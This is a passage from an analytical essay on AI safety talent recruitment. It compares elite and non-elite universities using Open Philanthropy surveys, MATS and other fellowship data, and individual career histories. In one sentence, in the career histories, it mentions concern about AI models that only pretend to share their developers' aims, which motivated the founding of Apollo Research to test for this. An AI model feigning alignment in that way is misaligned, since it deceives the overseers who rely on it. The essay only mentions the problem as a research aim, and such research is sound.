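The yield would probably fall sooner, because the keenest students join first and the same posters reach the same people. Buck Shlegeris, who helped manage an EA grant fund, seems to have expected something like this. In a memo that CEA quoted, he recommended that students at suitable universities take up organizing if their group had less than two full-time workers' worth of labour. However, A admits a new class every year.

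Now suppose that 60% of A's recruits would have entered the field anyway, through friends, professors or a nearby office, against 20% of B's. Recruitment then adds only 20 of the 50 people found in A and 4 of the 5 found in B, so A's advantage falls from tenfold to fivefold. A's yield now drops to B's after organizers have recruited 80% of A's suitable students, and B's share of the people whom recruitment could add rises from 71% to 83%. Only an extreme difference would remove A's advantage by itself, with 92% of A's recruits entering the field anyway against 20% of B's.

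Open applications can do more, because online courses and research programmes advertise widely and spend most of their time on the people who apply. How far this helps B depends on how many unsuitable students apply. If 20% of the suitable students and 1% of the unsuitable students in each set apply, about half of A's applicants are suitable (200 of 390), but only 9% of B's (480 of about 5,260). If only 0.1% of the unsuitable students apply, the figures are 91% for A and 50% for B.

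| Additional people found | Set A | Set B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 students contacted at random | 20 | 4 | 5 times |
| Per 1,000 applicants, if 1% of unsuitable students apply | 205 | 73 | 2.8 times |
| Per 1,000 applicants, if 0.1% of unsuitable students apply | 365 | 401 | 0.9 times |

In the last row, A no longer has an advantage. The example assumes that suitable students in B see the advertisement and believe it is meant for them as often as students in A do.

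It is also unclear whether unsuitable people will stay away. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, its leader wrote in comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*. The drop could mean more weak applicants, or more good ones competing for scarce places. The MATS leader argued that the field can safely advertise widely because most smart people are still outside it and later stages can filter out unsuitable applicants. The critic answered that people who want the field's money and jobs learn to look suitable, which makes every signal of talent less reliable, and that some of those turned away will press for lower standards. The MATS leader reported little such pressure so far. If the critic is right, self-selection will work less well as the jobs become more attractive, and recruiters will have more reason to rely on outside filters, such as Harvard's admissions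 process.

### Critical mass

The example counts recruits one at a time, but a club needs more than one interested member. Marcel D's group at Mississippi, described in a reply to Lemien, had this problem. Marcel D worked on the group for 5 to 10 hours a week, put up flyers, offered free pizza, got a notice into the honors college newsletter and spoke to classes with 150 to 200 students in all. The one person who had agreed to help organize dropped out, nobody else took over, and attendance did not last into a second semester. At the invented rates above, 200 students would include ten suitable people in A and one in B. Marcel D also mentioned the pandemic, a thesis and not knowing about retreats or introductory fellowships, so the choice of university may not have been decisive.

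A large university can have enough suitable students for a club and still be a hard place to start one, because those students are hard to find. If B consisted of 20 universities of 24,000 students, each would have 120 suitable students, far more than a club needs. Commenters on CEA's advertisement suggested starting with honors colleges, which are selective programmes inside large public universities. One commenter, who had attended Penn State and Princeton, said that Penn State's honors college had SAT scores similar to Princeton's. An organizer there could get much of the benefit of density without being at a famous university.

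Density alone does not keep a group active, either. CEA says that Stanford's EA group "went dark" in 2016 after people graduated and moved away, with only one active member for a few years. Bergal and Zabel saw substantial variation even among groups at the top universities, which they took as a sign that moderate differences between organizers matter a great deal. Bergal preferred a small core of members having serious discussions to a constant effort to attract more people. Zabel thought it would be worth raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour if that added five percentage points to the chance of a very strong group. Such a group might have more than twice as many strong members as a median one.

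If organizers matter this much, a funder may do better by backing an excellent organizer at Wisconsin than a mediocre one at Yale. Critical mass would then be a reason to give each chosen group enough support, but only a weak reason to choose famous universities.

### Influence after graduation

In 2024 CEA defined top universities as those that consistently graduate a high concentration of people who become influential leaders, thinkers and philanthropists. It used much the same test to pick its focus universities in 2021. Someone who believes that these graduates gain influence more easily can favour recruiting at Harvard even if its students are no more able than students elsewhere.

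Joris, who led CEA's university groups team, thought that most of the talented people EA would want are outside the few top institutions, and was sad that a small part of the population has such outsized opportunities to shape the world. But since some people do have those opportunities, Joris thought CEA should try to reach them. Joris estimated that the team had spent about 20% of its time over several months on its pilot universities and at least 30% on broad support for groups everywhere. The pilot covered ten groups and the broad support reached hundreds of organizers, so a pilot group got far more attention than an ordinary one.

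In the two-set example, counting each of A's recruits as twice as influential would turn the 0.9 in the last row of the table into 1.8. The amount of extra influence probably depends on the job. A well-connected graduate may get a hearing in government when an equally able person without connections would not, whereas a technical result is useful whoever finds it. It is also hard to tell how much of the extra influence comes from the university, because many of its students come from rich or well-connected families.

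*On elitism in EA* argues that recruiting from the same 10 to 20 universities, which have similar students, makes groupthink more likely, a drawback that none of these calculations include. A young field may benefit less from twenty recruits who all make the same mistake than from fifteen who would notice one another's mistakes. A commenter added that recruiting this way leaves decisions about how to help the world to the people who least need help and know least about what its problems feel like.

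### What could test the premises

Once people agree on what they are measuring, it is a question of fact how common suitable students are, how many a group needs and how much influence a university confers. The multiplier and heavy-tail arguments are partly factual, but they also depend on a judgement about which work in AI safety is valuable, so two people could agree on everything a recruit did and still disagree about whether it helped.

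| Premise | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| Recruiting someone can match a career of one's own | Later careers of applicants who narrowly got into a programme, compared with those who narrowly missed |
| A few people do most of the valuable work | Ratings of people's work some years on, set against predictions written down when they applied |
| Suitable people are more common at selective universities | The same test, given to comparable samples of students at many universities |
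| A group needs a critical mass | Survival and results of groups with similar money and mentoring at different universities |
| Famous universities make influence easier to gain | Later positions of people who were equally able at 18 and went to different universities |

Hardly any of this evidence exists for AI safety. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit of 17 programmes, found that none had published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. Programmes that mentioned a counterfactual had asked participants to estimate it themselves. So there are no good figures to replace the invented 60% and 20%, even though those two numbers halved A's advantage.

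The existing evidence mostly concerns where people in the field come from. In its 2020 survey, for instance, Open Philanthropy found that 61% of respondents had studied at a top-15 university. That figure could reflect where talent is, where recruiters looked, or whom Open Philanthropy's staff happened to know.

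## Career surveys: how many people in the field came from top universities

Open Philanthropy ran its survey between September and November 2020 to learn which efforts had brought people into the work it wanted to support, which it called longtermist priority work. This mostly meant reducing risks from advanced AI, preventing catastrophic pandemics, and expanding EA and related communities. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, sorted the respondents by field but classed many as "unsure/unclear", partly because they were still fairly young.

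### How Open Philanthropy chose and weighted the respondents

Open Philanthropy selected people for the survey instead of taking volunteers. It asked well-connected advisers in each field to recommend people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good. Under its two rough tests, an adviser should be willing to spend at least a few hours a year helping the person, and to give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organization to keep the person in the field. Claire Zabel, who managed the project, then adjusted the list with help from colleagues and other advisers.

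Open Philanthropy wanted to survey recent entrants, meaning people it had identified as promising, or come to see as more promising, since mid-2017. It only partly succeeded, because respondents had first heard of EA or related ideas in 2015 on average. Rose estimates in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the influences they reported date from 2015 to 2018. The survey therefore describes people who found the field before students set up separate AI safety groups in 2022.

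Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take its survey and paid each of the 217 who replied $200 for about three hours' work. It then gave each respondent a weight based on how much good it expected their career to do, so someone with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with 50 each. One adviser read everyone's career history and plans and proposed a weight for each person. Other advisers proposed different weights where they disagreed, and Open Philanthropy averaged the results. Most people's weights were below 100, and a few were far above it. Open Philanthropy called the weights highly uncertain and noted that people who had been in the field longer tended to get higher ones because they had had more time to do something impressive.

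### The university figures

Open Philanthropy defined top universities as the first 15 in an average of two world rankings. About 132 of the 217 respondents (61%) had studied at one of them, as undergraduates or graduate students. About 95 (44%) had done so as undergraduates. Adding Berkeley to the list would have raised the 61% to 66%. The rankings leave out colleges that teach only undergraduates, so Williams and Swarthmore don't count as top universities here.

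The 44% figure is better for a question about recruiting undergraduates. The other 17 percentage points represent about 37 people who went to a top-15 university only for graduate study, and some of them may have gone because they already wanted to do this kind of work. Oxford housed the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, two research centres that many respondents would have wanted to join. Open Philanthropy thinks this partly explains why so many respondents did graduate work at Oxford.

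The other 56% of respondents took their first degree elsewhere. Open Philanthropy compared the 44% with results from the 2019 EA Survey, which anyone who identified with EA could fill in. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* reports that 310 (20%) of the 1,556 people who named their undergraduate university had attended one of the world's top 20. Oxford and Cambridge accounted for 7.7% of the answers and the Ivy League for 6.8%. Using its own list of 15 universities, Open Philanthropy put the top-university share at about 15%.

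Graduates of top-15 universities were about 2.9 times as common among Open Philanthropy's respondents (44%) as in EA generally (15%). The odds of having been an undergraduate at a top-15 university were 44 to 56 (0.79) for Open Philanthropy's respondents and 15 to 85 (0.18) for the EA Survey's, which gives an odds ratio of about 4.5. If all of Open Philanthropy's respondents had come from a population like that of the EA Survey, a graduate of a top-15 university would have been about 4.5 times as likely as anyone else in that population to end up among them.

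Neither survey is a random sample. Rethink Charity reached people mainly through EA's own media, and more than a third of its 2,513 valid respondents did not give a usable answer about their university. The baseline for comparison is also EA, which already drew heavily on famous universities. The figures of 2.9 and 4.5 therefore greatly understate how concentrated Open Philanthropy's respondents were compared with all students.

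The response rate is a smaller concern. The true figure for those invited would have been 39% instead of 44% if none of the 25 people who did not reply had been undergraduates at a top-15 university, and 50% if all of them had.

If the advisers had rated respondents from top universities as more promising than the others, weighting each person would have raised the top-university share. The undergraduate share was 44% with or without the weights, and the 61% figure barely changed. By this small test, the advisers rated people from top universities no higher, on average, than the others on the list.

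This result might suggest that the advisers did not hold Harvard graduates to a lower standard, since people chosen by a lower standard should have had lower weights. But people in Open Philanthropy's circle made both sets of judgements with career histories in front of them, so the comparison would not reveal a bias that affected both. The result also doesn't show how common promising people are at different universities, because it covers only people the advisers already knew and admired.

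### Differences among the top universities

The survey is more informative when used to compare universities that are about equally hard to get into. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, 8% at Oxford and 8% at Cambridge. MIT had about 4,500 undergraduates in 2019, while Oxford and Cambridge had about 12,000 each. That is roughly 3.4 respondents per 1,000 students at MIT and 1.4 at Oxford or Cambridge, so an MIT student was more than twice as likely to become a respondent. Yale's rate was similar to MIT's, and Harvard's and Stanford's were similar to Oxford's and Cambridge's. These numbers are small, however. MIT's 7% is about 15 people, and with five fewer, an MIT student would have been about 1.6 times as likely to become a respondent.

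MIT's high rate does not match what respondents said about student groups. Open Philanthropy asked how much each influence had helped or hindered them. It gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and subtracted the same numbers for hindrance. Of the 217 respondents, 155 reported some contact with a local group. They mentioned 66 groups, nearly all of them EA groups.

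| Groups | Share of all points for groups | Share when respondents count by weight |
|---|---|---|
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at the top 15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

The groups at the other eleven top universities therefore shared only 12% of the points, or 8% by weight. Rose named Princeton and MIT as places where a group might achieve much more.

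The groups at Princeton and MIT did less well than those at Harvard and Stanford, which suggests that the quality of the students was not all that mattered. The four leading groups were older and so had more time to affect people, whereas some groups at other top universities started only in 2016 or later. A fair number of respondents had also founded or run the groups they credited. Running a group may well have changed their plans, but someone keen enough to found an EA group was probably already close to an EA career.

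Even so, MIT's graduates became respondents at more than twice Oxford's rate, apparently with little help from an MIT group. This counts against the idea that student groups explain the whole concentration. Some of these graduates may have found the field through Harvard's groups nearby or through writing online. Subject of study could also matter, since 68% of respondents had studied science, engineering or a related technical subject, as most MIT students do. But Yale's rate was about as high, and Yale is not mainly a technical university.

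### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023. Bergal (2026) published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The 329 people counted included employees of AI companies, staff of AI safety and policy organizations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. The survey asked them to name the four influences that had mattered most to their current career, without giving them a list to choose from.

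University groups came first, with 82 mentions (25% of respondents). 80,000 Hours followed with 66 (20%), then EA conferences with 38 (12%) and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential author on AI risk, with 37 (11%). MATS, which was still new, had 6.

University groups' first place depends partly on how Bergal's team sorted the answers, which Bergal describes as somewhat subjective. "University group" covers every club at every university, while each author has a separate entry. Yudkowsky, Will MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander received 101 mentions in total. Some respondents may have named two or three of them, so between 37 and 101 people named at least one. A single category for books and blogs could have ranked above university groups.

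Bergal does not say which universities the 82 people attended, or whether their groups taught EA or AI safety. The result therefore supports funding student groups in general, but a funder cannot use it to choose between Harvard and Ohio State. Three-quarters of respondents did not name a university group, though some of them must have attended universities that had none.

### What an unprompted answer can show

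An unprompted answer is one that respondents come up with themselves. In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy asked about influences both with and without prompts. Respondents first brainstormed about what had increased the good they could expect to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. Open Philanthropy told them to look beyond EA, and many wrote down things like a supportive family or a naturally open mind. They then picked the four most important items, and only later saw a list of 34 organizations, authors, groups and forums to rate.

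The two methods gave different rankings. On the weighted measures, local and student groups came first or tied for first when people answered unprompted, but fourth or seventh when they used the list. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when people saw its name on the list, and 13th or 15th when they did not. In a sample of 50 people, about a fifth wrote down one organization, author or group as a top influence but later, when shown the list, preferred a different one that they had not put in their top four.

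Rose suspects that when people see an organization's name, they sometimes answer whether they like it instead of whether it helped them. But a list can also remind people of something important they had forgotten, so Open Philanthropy recommended weighting the measures about equally.

The 82 people who named a university group did so without seeing it on a list, so the group was probably a memorable part of how they see their own careers. It is much less clear what they would have done without it, because a student already heading for the field could still sincerely put the group in the top four.

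The count could also be too low, because someone who changed plans after talking with a friend from the club may name the friend instead of the club. Among the top influences that Open Philanthropy could assign to a particular person, organization, piece of writing or meeting place, individual people received about 30% of the credit, and groups and forums about 10%.

Answers to an unprompted question could still be influenced by who was asking. Respondents knew that the survey came from Open Philanthropy and what it was interested in, and in 2020 their answers were not anonymous to its staff. Many of them worked in fields where Open Philanthropy was a major funder.

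### Talent or visibility

Bergal reports that 60% of the 2023 respondents put a programme or organization that Open Philanthropy's field-building team was funding among their top four influences. This is weaker evidence that the funding worked than it appears, because Open Philanthropy found some of its respondents through organizations that do field-building. An organization could bring someone into the field and later suggest them for the survey, where they would name it as an influence. Bergal acknowledges this problem and says the team tries to correct for it in its own use of the data, but gives no corrected figure.

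The university figures from 2020 are circular in much the same way. The oldest student groups were at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, so students there had more chances to hear about the field, meet people who worked in it and, a few years later, be recommended by a well-connected adviser. Open Philanthropy expected that it had missed many good people, some because its advisers did not know them.

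Suppose, using invented numbers, that EA has 1,000 people and 150 of them were undergraduates at a top-15 university, the same proportion as in the EA Survey. Advisers recommend 61 people for a survey, 27 from top universities and 34 from elsewhere, so 44% are from top universities. At least three situations could produce this result.

| Situation | Suitable people from top universities | Suitable people from elsewhere | Suitable people whom the advisers miss |
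|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people are 4.5 times as common at top universities, and advisers know all of them | 27 of 150 (18%) | 34 of 850 (4%) | 0 |
| Suitable people are equally common everywhere, but advisers know fewer of those from elsewhere | 27 of 150 (18%) | 153 of 850 (18%) | 119 |
| A mixture of the two | 27 of 150 (18%) | 72 of 850 (8.5%) | 38 |

In the first situation, a funder who searched harder among EA members from other universities would find nobody new. In the second, the same search could find 119 people, more than four times the number of suitable people from top universities. Both situations give the same survey result. The odds ratio of 4.5 is the product of two unknown numbers: how much more common suitable people are at top universities, and how much more likely the advisers are to know about them. In the mixed case, each number is about 2.1.

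The example also leaves out anyone who never encountered EA, so it probably understates how many people a recruiter could miss. If student groups were mostly at famous universities, the 15% in the EA Survey partly reflects where recruiters went.

The surveys also mostly miss people who left the field. Rose describes the 2020 survey as primarily "data about success stories", with very little about people who started towards this work and then turned away, or whom the community put off. A club that produced three researchers and alienated thirty other students would look the same in such a survey as one that produced three and alienated nobody. This matters for the critics' complaints about pressure and hasty career changes, because the students with the most to complain about are the least likely to have received an invitation.

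None of this makes it more likely that talent is equal across universities than that it differs. The earlier arguments about admissions tests and prizewinners give some reason to expect a difference, and MIT's high rate is easier to explain if its students were unusually suited to the work or interested in it. But the 44% doesn't measure the size of that difference, and a funder who attributes all of it to talent will put too much money into the places where it has already looked.

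Open Philanthropy collected the data for a better test. Of its 217 respondents, 62 reported no contact with a local group. If top universities were about as common among those 62 as among the rest, the groups would probably not be the main cause of the concentration. If they were much less common, recruitment would look more important. The test would be imperfect because the advisers' contacts would still affect who was among the 62, and people at universities without a group are more likely to have had no contact with one.

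### Surveys since 2023

No public survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to report respondents' universities, so the most recent figures are from 2020 and may be out of date. Bergal thinks that many more people came to AI safety through EA before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. This change could have made the field less dependent on a few universities with old EA groups, or more concentrated if the new AI safety groups grew fastest at places like Harvard and MIT.

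Several more recent sources describe people's education or careers, but not which universities they attended. MATS surveyed its former participants in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It reports where they work, whether they have published and whether they have received funding, and warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* tracks applicants' level of education and whether they are still enrolled.

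For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) recruited about 125 alignment researchers, almost all through an open post on the discussion site LessWrong. This avoided relying on a funder's contacts but favoured people who read that site. They describe participants' age, gender, politics, experience and employer, but not which university they attended.

The most promising source may be a dataset of 647 participants in nine fellowships, including MATS. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay compiled it by hand from LinkedIn profiles, which usually list a person's universities. Clay studied how people move between fellowships and suggests the effect of academic background as a topic for further research. The raw data is available on request. Counting the universities would be fairly quick, and would give a much newer figure than Open Philanthropy's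 for a group that Open Philanthropy's advisers did not choose.

That figure would still describe only people the fellowships had accepted. MATS also has information about the applicants it rejected, which a survey of successful people can't provide. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round, and it made about 120 offers. If MATS published the share of top-university graduates among applicants and among those with offers, readers could see how much of the concentration existed before it selected anyone.

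## Career histories and publication records: researchers from outside elite universities

In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, 61% of respondents had studied at a top-15 university and 39% had not. Nine career histories that Bergal published in March 2026, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, give some idea of how people in the second group entered the field. Bergal asked each person how they came to their present work and what had mattered most, and had Claude, an AI model, summarize most of the stories.

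At least five of the nine went to Harvard, Oxford or Cambridge. Ryan Kidd, who studied at the University of Queensland in Australia, is the only one Bergal clearly places at a less famous university. Bergal calls the selection partly cherry-picked, so these proportions can't be generalized to the field as a whole. The stories are more useful as accounts of how each person got into the field.

### Careers that began elsewhere

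In high school, Kidd read the discussion site LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's online novel. He did not expect powerful AI soon until he came across the idea again through EA around 2020. While doing a physics PhD at Queensland, he helped run the university's EA group. His interest in catastrophes moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, and then to AI after he read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival.

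He took the first round of the AI Safety Fundamentals course and applied to two research groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, but both turned him down. He then joined the pilot of MATS, which included an online reading group. In 2022 he travelled from Australia to Berkeley for a workshop called Icecone, where he met funders, researchers and many future colleagues. While a participant in MATS, he sent one of the organizers a document on improving the programme, and they invited him to join the team. He has co-led MATS since late 2022, and MATS now lists him as its chief executive.

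When asked to rank his influences, Kidd put the Queensland EA group first, ahead of the book, the workshop and MATS itself. Queensland was not one of CEA's focus universities, but a student group there could still start a career that later shaped one of the field's main training programmes.

Marius Hobbhahn took a longer route into AI safety. In his first week at university, in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines more capable than people. He studied cognitive science alongside computer science, then took a master's degree and started a PhD in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. In 2022 a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, paid for some research on the side. He paused the PhD and joined MATS in early 2023. There he concluded that the biggest problem was a model that only pretends to share its developers'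 aims, and that nobody was building tests for this. He founded Apollo Research to build them.

Bergal does not name Hobbhahn's university, and Hobbhahn hardly mentions it. He credits people who already took AI safety seriously, the grant, which removed his worries about money and a stable career, and MATS, which gave him time to experiment and his first colleagues. He told Bergal that Apollo definitely would not exist without MATS. MATS's advertisements for applicants quote a slightly weaker version, "almost certainly". But Hobbhahn had been preparing for this work for years before MATS existed, so the programme probably affected what he did in AI safety more than whether he entered the field.

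Other people have entered the field by running a campus group. According to Georgia Tech, Gaurav Sett, who founded its group, is now doing a PhD at RAND's public policy school and has a fellowship at the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Jeremy Kintana directed the group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, then joined Kairos, and now also advises the AI Safety Seeding Initiative. William Anderson, another director of the Wisconsin group, was still an undergraduate when UW–Madison posted a short biography of him, *Anderson, William*. By then he was doing research with two Wisconsin professors and had a 2025 summer fellowship at the Existential Risks Lab of the University of Chicago, a more famous university.

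These careers are good evidence that people don't need a degree from Harvard or Oxford to do well in AI safety. They are much weaker evidence about universities in general, because Queensland, Georgia Tech and Wisconsin are large research universities with strong science departments. A funder could not use these careers to judge what to expect from a small college with no machine learning course.

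### The Harvard careers in the same collection

Three of Bergal's nine were at Harvard. Gabriel Wu received a copy of *The Precipice*, the book that persuaded Kidd, when he arrived as a first-year. He joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about threats to humanity's survival. That led to a long workshop in California and then to REMIX, a research bootcamp. He later directed the Harvard AI Safety Team and now works on alignment at OpenAI. He thinks the team's older members made a difference because they believed in him and kept reminding him to apply for things.

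Adam Kaufman joined the team's reading group and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat for the Harvard and MIT groups, he talked in a hot tub with Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab in Berkeley. Kaufman then did MATS at Redwood and now works there. He thinks he probably would not have the job without that conversation.

Max Nadeau believed in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but he did not know that anyone was working on the risks. Contacts he made in college got him invited to a small retreat in California, and he called his attendance there "extremely random". Someone at the retreat offered him a job as a teaching assistant at a Redwood bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He had expected to stay three days but stayed six weeks. The job turned into an internship, through which he met Ajeya Cotra, who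 offered him a job by the time he graduated. He now makes grants at Coefficient Giving.

The Harvard students could more easily meet people who could offer them work. Kidd and Kaufman both met Shlegeris early on, but Kidd had to fly in from Australia, whereas Kaufman met him on his own club's retreat. The Harvard students' reading material was no better, however. Wu and Kidd had the same book, and Neel Nanda, a Cambridge graduate who now works at Google DeepMind, found the field at 14 through the same online novel as Kidd.

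It is less clear that Harvard sped up careers. The three Harvard students were doing professional research before they graduated, while Hobbhahn waited seven years for his first grant. But there were far fewer programmes to apply to in 2015. Kidd, who started around 2020, was helping to lead MATS about two years later, and he had already completed most of a physics PhD.

Being at an elite university may also have mattered less than it seems in hindsight. Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours online before going to Oxford. Brewer guesses that the people there who already cared about AI safety sped things up by about six months, though they also led to a summer fellowship that might not have happened otherwise. Nanda already knew some of the researchers an 80,000 Hours adviser introduced, but had not thought to contact them.

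These stories can't show how often people succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Harvard club had 300 members and three of them had excellent careers, while a Queensland club had 20 members and one did. Harvard would supply three of the four success stories, but a Queensland member would have been five times as likely to succeed. Like the surveys, the stories leave out people who stopped. Kidd carried on after two rejections, but a Queensland student who gave up after the second would not appear in any collection of such stories.

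A record of a whole cohort is better in this respect. MATS reported on all 36 participants in an extension of one of its 2024 programmes. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety, but 17%, or about six people, still had no job that December. If MATS had included where each person studied, the record would be better evidence about universities than testimonials are.

### Backgrounds of people in MATS, SPAR and BlueDot

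About half of MATS fellows are international, according to MATS, and many successful ones came from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies. This is a sign of openness, but nationality doesn't show whether a fellow attended an elite university, since an international fellow may well have studied at Oxford. MATS reported that 48% of its 63 participants in winter 2023-24 were studying for a degree and 10% already had a PhD. Many people therefore arrive after leaving university, when a campus club can no longer recruit them.

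MATS has recently published more about its selection than most programmes. Its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares applicants' gender and race across four rounds. In summer 2026, MATS also replaced separate reviews for each research stream with a central review that hid some information from reviewers. If that information included university names, a comparison with earlier rounds could show how much a well-known university's name used to help applicants.

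SPAR reaches more places, with 309 participants in 55 countries in its autumn 2025 round. That is an average of fewer than six per country, though as many as 255 could have been in one country, with one in each of the others. For spring 2026 SPAR offered over 130 projects, with mentors from Google DeepMind, RAND and Apollo, and from universities including Harvard, Oxford and MIT. A student anywhere with a good internet connection could in principle work with a Harvard researcher.

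80,000 Hours' figures for BlueDot Impact cover people and jobs, not countries or universities. BlueDot teaches online, so it could be recruiting widely, but it could also be teaching many people who first heard about AI safety from a club at Harvard.

Kairos has a list of its roughly 80 former participants in full-time jobs, which it made by having an AI agent search for everyone in its records and then checking each result by hand. Kairos says many of them had not been through any other organization's programmes. Looking up where they studied would take a day or two, and would show whether open programmes bring in a different population from the one in Open Philanthropy's survey.

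### Groups and programmes outside the most famous universities

The Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative, one of two groups that the AI Safety Seeding Initiative picked out as strong, started in spring 2023 and describes itself as an incubator for careers. It has run training courses and briefings for members of Congress. Robey reports in *Researchers, policymakers gather to decode the future of AI* that it also held a symposium with the university's computing school, which drew over 150 students, researchers and policymakers and had speakers from the state legislature, MIT and Brown. This level of activity is impressive for a student club, but the only career outcomes on record here are those of its directors.

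There is even less evidence about the other group, at Boston University. AISA's *Towards Superintelligence, Alignment, and Safety*, the notice for the group's introductory dinner one spring, lists 62 people as having attended and mentions technical and policy courses, reading groups and research opportunities. Boston University is a short walk across the river from MIT, and its students can go to talks and meet researchers at two of the best-funded groups in the world. The Boston University group's success would therefore not show that a group can do as well in a city with no AI safety researchers.

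Georgia Tech has the best-documented results. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members got AI safety roles that year, though they call the year an outlier. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative lists places at MATS, METR, Anthropic's fellowship and the Georgia House of Representatives, among others. Some of these are training places rather than jobs, and several members went to SPAR, which is part-time. Members have also published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years. These results are close to what supporters hope for from a group at Harvard or MIT, but Georgia Tech is a public university that was not on CEA's list. Atlanta is also far from the main centres of AI safety research, so proximity cannot explain the results.

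The group at the University of British Columbia had a more modest aim. Lucy and Josh hoped that within two years at least four people would be working on AI safety because the group existed. They later knew of about seven former participants in the field, which would meet the goal only if most of them were there because of the group. About 50 people took part in the group's programmes in its first year. Even two or three real career changes would be a good result for a club run by volunteers.

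Outside North America, the evidence is mostly testimonials. In Pathfinder's publicity, Carola, an organizer at the University of Turin, says the group there would not exist without the programme's help. Pathfinder had reason to quote a grateful organizer, but if the claim is right, modest support can matter more in Turin than at Harvard, where the group already had money and an office.

In April 2026, ten people in Cape Town finished a three-month research fellowship, run by AI Safety South Africa, on how AI systems and people can cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* says that about 1 in 100 applicants got a place, which implies roughly 1,000 applications. That is a lower acceptance rate than in MATS's summer 2026 round, which offered a place to about 1 applicant in 18. Mentors came from Google DeepMind, MIT, the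 University of Toronto and elsewhere. Two fellows, Oscar Duys and Joseph Low, built a tool to explore whether AI agents can faithfully represent people's views in a group discussion.

The fellowship seems to have recruited more people from elsewhere than from Cape Town. The ten fellows came from eight countries, only two of them African, so at most four fellows came from Africa. The Foundation published its account in June, two months after the fellowship ended, which was too early to show much about careers. The number of rejected applicants, about 990, may be the more important finding. If even 5% of them were good enough, the programme turned away about five times as many suitable people as it accepted.

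### Publications and the trouble with affiliations

Another way to look for outsiders is to check who writes the field's papers. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science PhD students, covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students chose the papers by hand, aiming to capture what people in the field regard as its canon. They began with well-known papers, followed leads from social media, LessWrong and prominent researchers' publication lists, and checked the result against four reading lists.

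They built two networks from these papers. The first links every pair of people who wrote a paper together. Each link from a paper with n authors has a weight of 1/√(n − 1), so the link from a two-author paper has a weight of 1 and each link from a ten-author paper has a weight of 1/3. This only partly keeps papers with many authors from dominating the network, because a ten-author paper has 45 pairs and still adds a total weight of 15.

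The second network links institutions. If a paper has *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another, the link between them has a strength of ln(1 + *ab*). For a paper with ten authors, the strength is about 3.3 if five come from each institution and 2.3 if nine come from one and one from the other.

The students then ranked institutions by eigenvector centrality, which gives a high score to an institution with strong links to other high-scoring institutions. Most of the top institutions are elite universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but rank much lower, because their staff more often write with colleagues at the same company. A paper written only by Anthropic employees adds nothing to the company's links with other institutions. The ranking therefore measures collaboration between institutions, and a university could rank first without having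 better researchers or training more of them.

The choice of papers could also favour elite universities. Two of the four reading lists came from Berkeley and Harvard. One commenter pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding the papers listed by MATS and similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. These programmes draw mentors from universities, and participants may give their graduate school as their affiliation, so work done at MATS can count as university work. The students acknowledged this problem and said they would look into it.

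A more basic problem for studying recruitment is that an affiliation shows where authors worked when they wrote a paper, but gives little evidence of where they studied. Before leading MATS, Kidd did independent research for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. A paper from that period with Stanford's name on it would have counted towards Stanford's centrality, although Kidd had trained at Queensland. Conversely, a Harvard graduate at Apollo counts only for Apollo.

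Job changes make affiliation an even less reliable guide to researchers' origins, especially for the people who connect others in the network. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across the 200 papers, but they made up over 60% of the authors in the top quarter for betweenness, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had moved in mid-career.

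Larger counts do not solve the problem. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, but compares only five companies with six leading American universities, so a strong group at Wisconsin would not appear in its results. To learn where researchers come from, someone would have to look up the 1,815 authors' degrees, though a random sample of 200 would probably be enough.

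### Barriers to entry

People who enter AI safety from outside elite universities may be unusual in having overcome obstacles that stopped others. The evidence for these obstacles is uneven, and nobody seems to have measured how many able people each one keeps out.

**Visas.** Most of MATS takes place in Berkeley. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a job-board notice, offers London as a fallback for people who cannot get an American visa. MATS also covers travel and visa costs. About half its fellows come from abroad, so it has clearly helped many people overcome this barrier. The need for a visa may still put off applicants who expect a refusal, and for some of them a British visa is no easier to get.

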